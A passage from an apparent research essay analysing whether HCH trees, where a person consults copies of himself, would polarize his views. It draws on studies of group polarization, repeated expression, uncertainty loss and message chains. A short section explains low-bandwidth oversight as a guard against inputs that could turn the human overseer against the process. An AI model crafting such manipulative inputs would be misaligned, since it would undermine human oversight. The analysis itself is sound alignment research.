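The supporters' average is +2, but the supporter at +3 has the highest ratio and so represents them best. If the others conform to his position, the group becomes more extreme. Conformity can therefore cause polarization if people conform to their group's most typical position rather than its average. The result depends on whom they compare themselves with. If the outsiders were at −4 and −5, the supporter at +2 would have the highest ratio, and the typical position would match the average. Turner and Wetherell proposed that when no rival group is present, members contrast their answer with the opposite end of the scale.

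In a 1990 experiment, Spears and two colleagues asked first-year psychology students to discuss several topics. The researchers told every student what psychology students typically thought, but reminded some that they were psychology students and told others that the study concerned personality differences. Students sat either in separate rooms or facing one another. As predicted, isolated students who thought of themselves as psychology students moved most towards the group's views. Isolated students who thought of themselves as individuals moved away from those views.

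The second result matters because it shows that isolation had no fixed effect. It strengthened whichever identity people already had in mind.

Other studies support parts of this account. In one, groups unscrambled sentences that brought either efficiency or patient care to mind, then discussed which of the two a hospital should prioritise. The value they had been reminded of influenced anonymous groups more than groups whose members saw one another's photographs. When only two members of a four-person group had read sentences about efficiency, the other two also came to favour it, again mainly in the anonymous groups.

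But Taylor and MacDonald, in *The Effects of Asynchronous Computer-Mediated Group Interaction on Group Processes*, followed dispersed groups through two weeks of email discussion and found no support for the account's predictions about polarization. Email is closer than live chat to how nodes communicate, since people write separate messages without waiting for an immediate reply.

### What group would Hugh belong to?

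Copies of Hugh look like an extreme case of what the social identity account describes. Experiments have strengthened group feeling by giving members similar images on a screen. The copies have much more in common because they are all the same person, so each can easily think of himself as one of the Hughs.

However, thinking of himself as one of the Hughs gives Hugh no new view to adopt. If every copy would answer +2, no copy's answer represents the group better than another's, and Hugh already holds the typical view. In the 1990 experiment, students could move towards the psychology students' views because those views differed from their own. If Hugh thinks of himself as an individual instead, he has no separate group to move away from.

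Copies might differ because they recall different arguments, and a root who asked several of them to rate the closure would see those differences. In the earlier example, some copies were at +3 and others at −1. But Hugh would have little reason to treat the copies at +3 as better examples of himself, since he knows they just happened to remember different things. This is an inference, but it suggests that copies would not conform to one another.

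Hugh also belongs to groups outside the tree, and a copy can know what their members think without meeting them. Suppose Hugh belongs to a cycling club whose members strongly support car-free streets. Spears and Postmes argue that people carry such norms with them, which is why a group can influence someone sitting alone at a computer. If a copy answers as a cyclist, he may favour car-free streets more strongly than he would as a resident who sometimes shops in Mill Street.

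For this to increase D, the tree must bring the cycling club to mind more than the original question does. The topic alone may remind the unaided Hugh of the club just as much. But if Hugh asks at the root, "What would cyclists gain from the closure?", he invites a copy to think as a cyclist. A neutral question about furniture shops would probably have the opposite effect. The mechanism therefore differs from that in a meeting, because Hugh's wording replaces the presence of other members.

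By the same reasoning, asking a copy to imagine Carla's objections may have a drawback. It may produce arguments Hugh had neglected, but it also brings a rival camp to mind, and groups tend to polarize more when a rival group is present. Hugh could reduce this risk by asking for the best objections to the closure without attributing them to anyone.

### Who reads the final answer?

Unlike the other nodes, the root has an audience outside the tree, the person who asked the original question and will read his answer. Spears and Postmes distinguish the effects of being unable to see other group members from the effects of being unidentifiable to people who might punish or criticise. When staff could identify them, students in one study were less willing to endorse behaviour that other students accepted but staff did not, such as copying from another student's essay. In another study, students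 endorsed such behaviour more when they could communicate by computer and see how much support they had.

These results are relevant to release from caution, the idea that people tone down their views until they find that others share them. Suppose Hugh's private support for the closure is +4, but he tells outsiders it is +2 because he doesn't want to seem extreme. The Hughs at the lower nodes write only for another Hugh, so they have no reason to tone down their views. The Hugh at the root may therefore read franker answers than he would hear at a public meeting.

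But frankness from a copy isn't the kind of support the students received. Hugh can't learn from it how many other people agree with him, and he still has to give his own answer to the same outside reader. He should be about as cautious as he would be without the machine, so this mechanism is probably blocked. There could be an exception if he copied a node's blunt wording into his answer without considering how it would look to others.

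An audience would be a larger problem in an experiment with paid workers, who know that researchers may read the answer at every node. Researchers comparing the workers' tree with an ordinary discussion would need to promise both groups the same privacy.

### The closest human procedure

The Delphi method is a way of consulting experts without holding a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the mid-twentieth century, initially for military forecasting. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median answer and the spread, and often some of the experts' reasons. The experts reconsider their answers, and the process repeats for several rounds.

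The Delphi method, like an HCH tree, removes interruptions, tone of voice and the influence of a senior person in the room. Unlike in a tree, every expert answers the same question several times and learns where the others stand, so experts can still compare their answers even without an audience.

Experts' answers usually converge over the rounds, but this doesn't require the average to move towards an extreme. It can happen simply because experts with unusual answers give way. If the coordinator also circulates reasons, however, persuasive arguments can influence the experts, and a one-sided panel may still polarize.

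Convergence also doesn't show that the final answer is accurate. If most of the experts share a mistake, the median pushes the few who disagree away from the better answer. Studies have often found Delphi more accurate than an unstructured meeting or a simple average of first answers, but not always, and the results depend on the kind of feedback experts receive. Delphi can outperform a meeting by reducing the influence of loud or senior people, which an HCH tree doesn't need to do.

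Hugh could run something like a Delphi round by asking several copies to rate the closure and then sending their median to new copies. This would steady his answer without making it more extreme, as averaging their ratings would, unless the copies also passed on their reasons. This suggests that removing the audience matters less than what Hugh passes between nodes.

### How much weight should Hugh give to himself?

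People may also become more extreme because agreement makes them more confident. This doesn't require an audience or a wish to impress anyone, so it could occur in a tree whenever Hugh reads several answers on the same side. The strength of this effect depends on how much he trusts answers he knows came from copies of himself.

The earlier research on repeated guesses gives a rough idea of how much their agreement is worth. Under the formula fitted to the Dutch casino data, n guesses from one person are worth

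1.5 / (1 + 0.5/n)

guesses from different people. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.43 people. Suppose Hugh's own judgment makes him 60% confident that the closure would raise takings, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that he has no other evidence. If ten equally reliable people independently reached the same judgment, the odds would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 98%. If the ten are copies of Hugh, the odds are only 1.5 raised to the power 1.43, or about 64%. An unlimited number of copies would take him to about 65%.

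These figures are only rough, but they show how large an error Hugh could make by treating his copies as a crowd.

Unlike most people in a discussion, Hugh knows that the others share his memories and habits of thought, so he can discount their agreement. Some evidence also suggests that people don't always overvalue agreement. In *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2015) gave participants private information about a shared risk and then showed them information from others. Many gave less weight to information that agreed with their own and more to information that conflicted with it. If people do this with strangers, Hugh may do it with copies of himself, whose agreement should surprise him even less.

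But he also has reasons to trust his copies. They have no motive to mislead him, and they judge arguments as he would. People shift more in groups whose members they like, and Hugh might likewise read a copy's answer less critically than a stranger's, especially since he might have made the same mistakes himself. The experiments on guessing twice don't show which tendency would be stronger, because the researchers averaged the guesses and the participants didn't have to decide how much to trust their earlier selves.

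An HCH tree therefore changes how agreement affects confidence without blocking the effect. Hugh should give little weight to the fact that ten copies agree with him, but he shouldn't discount their reasons in the same way. If a copy remembers that the side streets are already closed to through traffic, that fact is as useful as it would be coming from Carla, provided the memory is correct.

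## Do short time budgets stop a node from talking itself into a stronger view?

People can become more extreme without hearing a new argument or learning that anyone agrees with them. Sometimes stating their own view several times, or thinking about it for a minute or two, is enough. Neither requires a group, so both could happen to a single copy of Hugh. But each copy works for a limited time, answers once and ends, and the next copy has no memory of what he wrote. He may not have enough time to talk himself into a stronger view.

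### How short is a short budget?

In one common picture of HCH, the person at each node has between 15 minutes and a day, while Christiano's earlier account of considered judgment allows a few days. Even 15 minutes is long compared with the time people had in the experiments on extremity. The students in Myers and colleagues' 1971 experiment discussed each dilemma for three minutes. In a study described below, groups covered six political issues in 16 minutes, and in another, people thought about a stranger for 90 seconds. If views can shift that fast, a 15-minute limit won't prevent it. Some people at the bottom of the tree may answer too quickly for their views to shift, such as the one who answers "Furniture and garden shops" as soon as he reads the question.

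A budget of days also creates a risk that an ordinary group discussion will take place inside a single node, which a 15-minute budget does rule out. The definition of considered judgment quoted in *Epistemology of HCH* lists conversation among the tools a person may use, along with reasoning, programming and experimentation. A Hugh with three days could therefore spend an evening discussing the question at his cycling club before answering.

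### Stating the same view again and again

In a normal discussion, the people who hear the most about an issue also tend to say the most about it, so it is hard to tell whether listening or speaking changed their views. *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) reports two experiments designed to separate the two effects.

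The first study used 140 students at the University of Colorado, in 35 groups of four. The members of each group leaned the same way on five political issues, such as national health care and military cuts. The researchers added a sixth issue on which members disagreed, because students in a trial run had noticed that they agreed about everything and stopped taking the task seriously.

Each student then had 15 one-minute meetings, each with one other member. One student spoke for 30 seconds about the issue on a slip of paper while the other listened in silence, and then they swapped. A fixed schedule determined who spoke about what. A student might state a view on one issue six times and on another not at all, and might hear about an issue up to five times. How often students spoke about an issue was almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

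The second experiment was closer to a real conversation. Groups of three talked for 16 minutes, and a bell rang every two minutes as a signal for one of them to change the subject. Two members had private instructions to keep raising two issues each, and they raised each issue about four times. The researchers analyzed 44 groups after excluding two whose members turned out to disagree.

In both experiments, students gave their final ratings on a 29-point scale, so a view could be up to 14 points from the middle. The table shows how much farther from the middle each kind of exposure moved students' views.

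| For each additional | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Time a student stated a view | +0.09 | +0.29 |
| Time a student heard someone else's view | +0.05 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Person a student heard from | +0.21 (borderline) | not estimated |

These effects are modest. Six statements in the first experiment would add about half a point, and hearing from all three other members would add slightly more. Four statements in the second would add a little over one point. The larger figure is less reliable because the researchers counted how often students spoke instead of fixing it in advance. Students whose views were already growing stronger may have raised the issue more often, in which case the shift caused some of the repetition.

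Repetition had more effect when other people took up the speaker's arguments. In half the groups in the second experiment, the researchers told the third member to reuse what the others said, with phrases such as "I agree with Andy that we should". In the other half, they asked all three members to avoid repeating one another. Each statement added 0.44 points in the first kind of group and 0.14 in the second, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

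The difference between the two kinds of group was statistically significant only when the researchers left out one group, whose members had said at least 30 times that they knew nothing about the issue. That exclusion is a reason for caution, but the first experiment's results were in the same direction. In that experiment, the researchers coded 16 of the 35 groups and found a correlation of 0.62 between how often members reused each other's arguments and how strongly repetition affected them. The correlation would probably be smaller across all 35 groups, because the researchers had picked those with the strongest and weakest effects.

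An earlier article by two of the same researchers shows that repetition can work without any discussion. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, had 61 students sit at a screen, one student at a time, and say aloud how they felt about each issue that appeared. An issue stayed up for nine seconds. On the same 14-point measure, the students' later ratings were this far from the middle:

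- 7.98 for issues they had not spoken about
- 7.78 after one statement
- 8.20 after three
- 9.08 after five

A single statement therefore did not strengthen a view, and a node makes only one. A tree nearly prevents repeated expression, as long as each copy answers one question once. In strong HCH, Hugh could send a copy repeated follow-up messages and have him restate his view each time, although Hugh could also go back to the copy's state before any of the restatements.

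The Hugh at the root might still repeat his view silently, thinking "this is a good idea" when he reads the question, when he writes his subquestions, and after each reply. In another experiment by Downing and colleagues, half of 150 students answered repeated questions by circling one of two words, such as "harmful" or "beneficial", and half by marking a nine-point scale. Repetition made views more extreme only among those who circled words, though the difference between the two groups was only marginally significant. The researchers think that students who marked the scale remembered roughly how strong their last answer was and stayed near it. If so, a Hugh who writes "+2" at the top of his workspace may become less extreme in his view than one who only tells himself that he is in favour.

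### Ninety seconds of thought

Abraham Tesser, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, studied people who didn't state their view between two ratings. In Tesser and Cowan (1975), *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, 64 students read lists of adjectives about imaginary people and rated each person on a scale from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers then picked four descriptions that the student had rated +3, +4, −3 or −4. The student reread one, gave it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling out an unrelated questionnaire. The student then rated the person again.

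Views became more extreme in 52% of cases after thought and 39% after distraction. The whole difference came from descriptions with four adjectives, for which ratings became more extreme by an average of 0.53 points after thought and less extreme by 0.34 after distraction. With eight adjectives, ratings became slightly less extreme in both conditions.

Tesser and Cowan hypothesize that this happens because people add details as they think. Someone who has read that a stranger is warm and honest may suppose that he is also generous, and then like him more. A longer description leaves less to fill in. Their data support this explanation only indirectly, since the students who had been thinking didn't list more thoughts that fitted their view than the distracted students did.

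On this account, a root who has read many detailed replies has less room to invent details than one who has read two short ones. The Hugh who went to +4 on Mill Street had read two reassuring sentences, so his situation was much closer to the four-adjective condition. He could easily have pictured full cafés and children on bicycles, although no copy had mentioned either.

Thinking time also matters in the example where Hugh has six arguments for the closure and three against. Suppose a longer budget lets a copy recall more of them, and he adds them up as before.

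| Arguments recalled | Average rating | Copies against the closure | Copies who recall only one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | +1 | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | +1.7 | 12% | 5% |
| 9 | +3 | 0% | 0% |

Copies with less time hold milder views on average and disagree with one another more, so a short budget does limit the shared lean. But a copy who has thought of only one argument doesn't know the case for the other side. If the root asks only one hurried copy for reasons, he gets a one-sided account, which will be against the closure one time in three.

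The model assumes that more time always brings a stronger view, but some evidence contradicts this. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports that the effect of thinking can reverse when people have too much time, and attributes the reversal to how confident they are in their thoughts. Perhaps Hugh's good reasons come to mind first and the later ones feel strained, though this is a guess and not one of the paper's findings. If it is right, a 15-minute limit might stop him when he is most sure of his view, whereas an hour would have left him less sure.

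How people use their time matters too. According to *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (2005), earlier research indicates that merely thinking about something should make attitudes more extreme, while analysing one's reasons should make them less so. Both effects may depend on the person, for instance on how dogmatic they are or how much they think they know. Dividing a question into parts, as Hugh does in HCH, looks more like analysing reasons than merely thinking about the question. That would make his views less likely to become more extreme, at least if he spends his 15 minutes working through the parts.

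### A shift that the baseline hides

If thinking for 15 minutes makes Hugh more enthusiastic, D would not show it. The tree's answer is compared with that of an unaided Hugh, who also has 15 minutes, so his view has already moved by the time he answers.

To see the effect, one would need a further copy who answers within a few seconds. Call his rating u₀, and suppose it is +1. With the earlier figures for Mill Street, the movement from his first reaction to the tree's answer is

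r − u₀ = (u₁₅ − u₀) + (uₗₒₙg − u₁₅) + (r − uₗₒₙg)

3 = 1 + 1 + 1.

One point comes from Hugh's first 15 minutes of thought, one from thinking for as long as the whole tree did, and one from the tree's structure. D is 2 because it leaves out the point from the first 15 minutes. By the definitions used here, polarization through thought alone is disguised at the root.

Hugh at the root may spend less time thinking about the closure than the unaided Hugh does. If he spends ten minutes writing subquestions and reading replies, he has only five left to think about his own opinion. The lost thinking time could then make his answer milder while the replies make it stronger, and D would show only the net result.

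The lower nodes are less prone to this effect. A copy asked which shops depend on drivers has no strong feeling about the answer, so there is little for thought to strengthen.

### What a hurried Hugh relies on

A tight time limit may have its own drawbacks. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski called the desire for any definite answer the "need for closure." Time pressure tends to increase it, and people who feel it strongly tend to settle on early information and resist changing their minds.

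Hugh's earliest information is his own lean. Settling on it would keep him at +2, not move him to +4, so haste alone is as likely to leave a view unchanged as to strengthen it. The danger is that he reads a favourable reply first and makes up his mind there. The reply about furniture shops may then not affect his view, even though he asked for it and has it in front of him.

People seem to underestimate how early they decide. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, report that people judge things as different as political candidates and new foods on much less information than they expected to need, so they collect more than they use. The person at the root of a tree could likewise ask ten subquestions, form his view after reading two replies, and believe that he had weighed all ten. One could test for this by giving the same replies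 to different copies of him in different orders. If the copies who read the favorable replies first ended with a more favorable view, the tree's answer would depend partly on the order of the replies.

A reader who puts in little effort also judges a message differently. Chaiken (1980) varied how much an issue mattered to readers, how many arguments a message contained and how likable its author was. In her first experiment, highly involved readers changed their opinions more after six arguments than after fewer, and the author's likability made no difference. Less involved readers responded to the author's likability but not to the number of arguments. In a second experiment, one argument from a likable author persuaded less involved readers more than five from an unlikable one.

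Low involvement isn't the same as lack of time, so these results apply to a hurried node only by analogy. But they fit a tree fairly well. Every reply comes from another copy of Hugh, so Hugh has no reason to doubt its author's honesty or good sense. A copy in the middle of the tree often doesn't know what his answer is for, which protects him from slanting it but also gives him less reason to care. If he has to read several replies quickly, he may accept a single confident sentence from another copy without asking what supports it.

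### Can commitment build up in the text?

Someone who has told a meeting three times that the closure will help shops may find it awkward to say he was wrong. A fresh copy of Hugh isn't tired and has no earlier statements or reputation for consistency to protect, so he can reject a doubtful-looking reply without admitting a mistake. Ten copies who each think for 15 minutes also start from the same point, so if each copy's rating becomes half a point more extreme, the average moves by half a point, not five.

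Replies can still carry an opinion from one copy to another. Brauer and colleagues give three possible reasons why people become more extreme when others reuse their arguments. Some of these reasons apply to a tree better than others.

- **The argument becomes easier to remember.** People may recall a point better after hearing someone else make it. This could happen to any node that reads a reply, because it works through text and doesn't depend on who wrote it.
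- **The speaker feels responsible.** He may become more committed once other people believe something because of him. The root has much less reason to feel this, since his copies believed it already and will never blame him if it proves false.
- **The speaker feels validated.** He may take the repetition as a sign that his argument was a good one. The researchers find this the most plausible reason, but they had no direct evidence for any of the three.

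Validation is the most worrying of these in a tree, because copies are more likely than anyone else to repeat Hugh's own arguments to him. Suppose Hugh, at the root, thinks of cleaner air as a benefit of the closure, then asks what the closure would do for the town. A copy with the same memories replies that the air would be cleaner. Agreement between copies should count for little, but he might feel encouraged anyway, particularly if he is short of time.

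A copy's doubts can also be lost when he passes on his answer. A copy who has spent 15 minutes on a question remembers which parts he was unsure of and can say so if challenged. But in weak HCH he has gone by the time anyone reads his answer, so he can't explain his doubts or withdraw it. The Hugh who receives "takings hold steady or rise a little" has no pride in the sentence, so he is freer than its author to reject it, but he has less information for deciding whether he should. If he copies it into his own answer, he passes it up a level just as firmly stated, although nobody in the tree ever became committed to it. A single step is enough to lose the doubts, but whether such claims grow stronger over many levels depends on the tree's depth.

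A longer budget would help here only if Hugh used some of it to write down his doubts. If a copy of Hugh works for a whole day and returns one firm sentence, his reader is no better able to judge it than if the copy had worked for 15 minutes, and the reader may trust it more if he knows how long it took.

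## What is lost when a node sees only returned answers?

In weak HCH, the person who reads an answer can't ask its author what he left out. The copy who thinks about shop takings can't talk to the copy who thinks about people who cannot walk far, although both work for the same Hugh at the root. Neither learns whether the root used, misread or ignored his reply.

In a meeting, everyone hears what the others say and can respond. A node in an HCH tree sees only the answers returned to it, which removes some of what pushes meetings towards extremes, but also the questions and objections that can moderate a group's views.

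### What can't happen without a response

Mutual reinforcement needs two people who can each respond to the other. Ann praises the cleaner air, Ben agrees and mentions the market, and Ann then makes her case more strongly. In the tree, a copy's reply may encourage the Hugh who reads it, but he can't respond to that copy. He can only pass his enthusiasm on to a new copy by writing it into his next subquestion, for example by asking what else the town would gain "given that takings will hold steady".

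A copy also can't become more stubborn when challenged, because nobody challenges him. The other copies can't silence him either. Suppose the root asks five copies whether the closure would help the town, and four think it would. At a meeting, the fifth might hear the others first and keep his doubts to himself. In the tree, he doesn't know he is outnumbered, so he writes what he thinks.

But the fifth copy can't defend his answer either. If Hugh likes the closure, he may assume that the copy misunderstood the question, and the copy can't correct him. A dissenter at a meeting could ask the others why they disagree, or repeat a point they had passed over. In the tree, the copy states his view once, and its influence depends on a single reader who already leans the other way.

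### Three answers of "yes"

Information that the copies leave out can matter a great deal when Hugh combines several replies. Suppose he decides that the closure will benefit the town only if three things are true: shop takings hold up, people who cannot walk far can manage, and the side streets can carry the extra traffic. He asks one copy about each. Each copy is 70% confident that the answer is yes but returns only the word "yes".

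Hugh reads three yeses and concludes that the closure would benefit the town. If the three premises are independent, however, the chance that all of them are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. The closure will probably fail at least one of Hugh's own tests. Each copy gave the answer he thought more likely, and Hugh's conclusion does follow from the three premises. The mistake comes from the missing 70%. Even with two premises the chance would be only 49%, and for Hugh to be 70% confident in all three, each copy would have to be about 89% confident.

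The premises may also depend on one another. For instance, traffic jams in the side streets could keep shoppers away. If Hugh knows only that each premise is 70% likely, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 10%, if no two are ever false together, to 70%, if they are all true in the same circumstances. Hugh therefore never has grounds for more confidence than a single copy had.

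The same three words could justify much more confidence if they answered a different kind of question. Suppose each copy finds independent evidence that takings would rise, and each piece alone would move an undecided person to 70%. Each piece then multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the three together raise even odds to 12.7 to 1, or about 93%. But copies who share one memory seldom have independent evidence, so trusting a chain of premises too much is probably a greater risk for Hugh than trusting agreement too little.

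Hugh has an advantage over a manager who reads strangers' reports, because he knows how he and his copies use the word "yes". Suppose he says it whenever he is more than half sure, and his confidence is then equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100%. A "yes" then stands for 75% confidence on average, so the probability that three independent ones are all correct is about 42%. A careful Hugh could adjust for this without seeing the copies' actual figures, though he would have to remember to do it.

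Whether the error strengthens Hugh's lean depends on which claim he divides into premises. A supporter of the closure may ask what must be true for it to succeed, while Carla asks what must be true for it to do harm. Both would become too confident in the conclusion they started with, and their trees' answers would diverge. If Hugh asked Carla's questions, the same error would move him towards her view.

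### How a claim loses its doubts

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon called it "uncertainty absorption" when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. That person's superiors then have little way to judge whether the conclusion is sound, so they have to rely on whoever drew it.

The 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons is a well-known case of uncertainty being lost as a report is passed on. A later RAND review, cited in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), found that the executive summary left out several of the report's qualifiers, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite as the draft moved up the chain of command. Political pressure, which copies of Hugh wouldn't face, may have contributed.

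Online experiments by Graeber and his co-authors, with more than 5,000 participants, show that pressure isn't necessary. Some participants listened to short forecasts about house prices in an unnamed American city and the revenue of an unnamed retailer. The researchers varied whether a forecast predicted an increase or a decrease and how reliable it seemed, for example by changing how confident the speaker sounded and which sources he cited. These participants then recorded voice messages passing on what they had heard, and could earn a bonus if their messages changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the originals did. Other participants heard either an original forecast or a retelling.

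Retelling a forecast once removed 34% of listeners' sensitivity to what the forecast predicted, but 91% of their sensitivity to how reliable it was. People who heard the original forecasts changed their own predictions twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings changed theirs about equally after both.

When the researchers asked, the speakers could still say how reliable the forecast was. On average, they also thought it was as important to pass on its reliability as its prediction. But reliability didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both, reliability was no longer lost more than the prediction was.

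Hugh could use the same remedy by ending each subquestion with "How sure are you, and why?" People seldom do this without prompting. In a large collection of everyday English conversations, Graeber and colleagues found that people who asked for information almost never asked directly how reliable it was. About a quarter of requests contained an indirect hint, such as a word expressing uncertainty, and replies to those requests were more likely to mention reliability.

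The 91% figure may be too high for a tree because nodes write their answers, and writing usually involves more planning than speaking. A copy also reports his own conclusion, and he may remember his own doubts more easily than a stranger's. But people leave out their own doubts too. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, some experts avoid stating how uncertain they are because they feel this would suggest more precision than they have. Hugh might hesitate to write "70%" for the same reason, and his reader would then have to guess how confident he was.

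Guessing can lead to underconfidence as well as overconfidence. In the retelling experiments, reliable forecasts came to seem less reliable and unreliable ones more reliable, while the average stayed the same. Fischhoff and Davis (2014), in *Communicating scientific uncertainty*, likewise warn that communicating uncertainty poorly can lead decision makers to put too much or too little faith in science.

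The effect on Hugh's confidence therefore depends on which side has the weaker evidence. Suppose he is 60% confident that the closure would raise takings. Two copies each recall a vague story that supports this, and each story should multiply his odds by 1.25. A third copy recalls solid figures against it, which should divide his odds by 4. Hugh should end at about 37%. But if none of the replies includes its source, he may give all three the same moderate weight, multiplying by 2 for each story and dividing by 2 for the figures, and end at 75%.

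If the vague stories had been against the closure and the solid figures in favour, the same mistake would have made Hugh less inclined to support it. But people tend to examine arguments more closely when they disagree with them, so he probably remembers more weak evidence for the side he likes. If so, losing the sources would strengthen his lean more often than weaken it.

### Messages that change as people pass them on

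People also lose facts when they pass on a message, and what remains may fit their own views better than the original did. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers analysed up to ten people in each chain.

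In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the second position in the chain and only three reached the end, all distorted. People later in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Different chains also lost different information. At the first position, about 53% of the information in one chain's message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. One chain came to focus on breast-feeding and another on Greenpeace protests.

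Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. The researchers' fitted curves suggest that about 11% of the reassuring statements and 24% of the alarming ones remained at the tenth position in the chain. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to make the message more alarming when they passed it on. This correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers used ratings taken after the discussions, so what people heard may have influenced how dangerous they considered triclosan.

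Listeners also seemed to move towards the message they received. The size of their change correlated at 0.55 with how far the message was from their starting view. However, both quantities subtract the same starting rating, so errors in that rating would produce some correlation even if the message had no influence. Such errors are likely because participants knew almost nothing about triclosan beforehand, and the starting rating was about chemicals in food and cosmetics in general.

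The finding most relevant to a tree, that chains of like-minded people amplify a message more, comes only from a computer simulation. Each simulated person moves part of the way towards the message, then tends to add statements that fit his new view and drop ones that don't. Suppose everybody initially rates a danger at 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and moves halfway towards whatever he hears. The first message contains ten alarming statements and ten reassuring ones. Without the model's random variation, the share of alarming statements would rise from 50% to only 56% after ten retellings, but reach 100% after about 37. From then on, each person who heard the message would move from 0.6 to 0.8.

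The people in a chain all know what the message is about, but many copies of Hugh can't tell which answer would support the closure. Each copy is also answering a specific question, so he is less likely to replace the fact his asker needs with an anecdote about something else. Copies who can guess the purpose of their questions, mostly those near the root, are more like the speakers in the experiment.

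The tree is worse off in another respect, because a node has only the written reply. People in the chains talked face to face for as long as they liked and could ask each other to explain or repeat things, but they still lost most of the facts.

### Facts that never come together

A group can overlook important facts even when nobody distorts them. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that groups may miss the best choice although their members together know enough to find it. Discussions tend to focus on what several members already know, so a fact that only one person knows may never come up.

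Groups are more likely to discuss facts that several members know, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of four neighbours independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows about Mill Street. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

The copies in an HCH tree all know the same facts, so this problem can't arise in its original form. Subquestions may help with a related problem, since they can bring out facts that Hugh knows but rarely thinks of.

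The tree has more trouble with facts that matter only in combination. The copy who thought about walking concluded that most people could manage if there was parking at each end of the street. Suppose the furniture shop owns the car park at the north end, and the copy who thinks about shops expects the shop to move out of town if it loses its Saturday customers. He replies that furniture shops would do badly. The root now has one reply that depends on the car park and another that implies the car park may close, but neither mentions that the shop owns it.

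Neighbours who discussed both the shop and the parking might have made the connection. Every copy of Hugh knows who owns the car park, but he has no reason to mention it unless he is thinking about the two together. To find the problem, Hugh would need to write a subquestion that covers both topics.

Here the missing connection is an objection to the closure, but it could equally have been a point in its favour. This kind of loss alone therefore makes the root's answer less reliable but not more extreme. Side effects often involve two parts of a town's life that people consider separately, so the tree can miss them. If side effects are more often bad than good, missing them would bias the root's answer towards change.

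### How much should a node be able to read?

A copy could avoid some of these losses by returning ten pages with all his evidence and doubts. Whether Hugh could read them depends on the tree's design. Iterated amplification can use high-bandwidth or low-bandwidth oversight. In the high-bandwidth version, the person at a node can read as much of the question and the replies as his time allows. In the low-bandwidth version, everything he reads must come from a limited set of possible inputs. He can pass longer material on to other copies, but he can't read it himself.

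The limit is a safety measure. Some text might be misleading or threatening enough to turn Hugh against the purpose of the process. A copy who read it could include it in his reply and affect the Hugh above him. If there are few enough possible inputs, researchers may be able to verify that none would have this effect. In principle, they could even record Hugh's response to each one and replace him with the resulting table.

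Christiano speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. The table shows roughly how much a node could read at each size.

| Kind of content | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
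| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The second row is the easiest to check, since two free choices from 10,000 words give 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possibilities. More words of typical English fit within the same number of possibilities because most combinations of words never occur. At the smaller size, "How much do you support closing Mill Street to cars on Saturdays?" would be two words too long before Hugh had read any replies.

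Such short messages would make it harder for copies to persuade one another. A copy could write "cafés gained", but he couldn't build a vivid case for the closure. Copies might still be able to send a longer argument in pieces. Christiano describes a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. Each supports his claims with simpler ones until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. Copies of Hugh could similarly check an argument for the closure one short step at a time. Arguments that rely on style or length would probably lose more force this way than sound arguments would.

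Short messages would limit how well copies could express their confidence less than how well they could give reasons and sources. Including one of ten confidence levels divides the possibilities for the rest of the message by ten, so a limit of 10⁸ possible messages would leave 10⁷ for everything else. "Yes, 70%" fits easily and would be enough to prevent the mistake with the three premises. Reasons and sources need much more space. "Walkers, I think, from one newspaper article about another town" is ten words long, which would leave no room for the question.

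Hugh would also lose knowledge that he can't put into words. A translator may recognise the right phrase only after reading the whole passage, and Hugh may need to consider a whole plan at once to feel that it wouldn't suit the town. This feeling could be prejudice or a sound objection, but he is less likely to have it if he sees only a few words at a time.

### What continuing exchanges would bring back

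Strong HCH addresses the problem differently, by keeping copies available after they reply. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes copies who can communicate directly and share an external memory. Hugh could ask the copy who wrote "takings hold steady" how sure he was, and learn that his answer rested largely on one newspaper article. He could also put the copy who knew about parking in touch with the one who expected the furniture shop to move.

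Shared memory would let the copies build up more knowledge than one node could work out alone. If Hugh had never learned calculus, a weak HCH tree would struggle to design a rocket, because each new copy would start without knowing calculus. In strong HCH, copies could save what they learned for later copies to use.

But exchanges that recover missing information can also restore conditions for polarization.

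| What strong HCH allows | What it could recover | What it could bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions to the same copy | His doubts, reasons and sources | Repeated statements of his view, and a wish to defend them |
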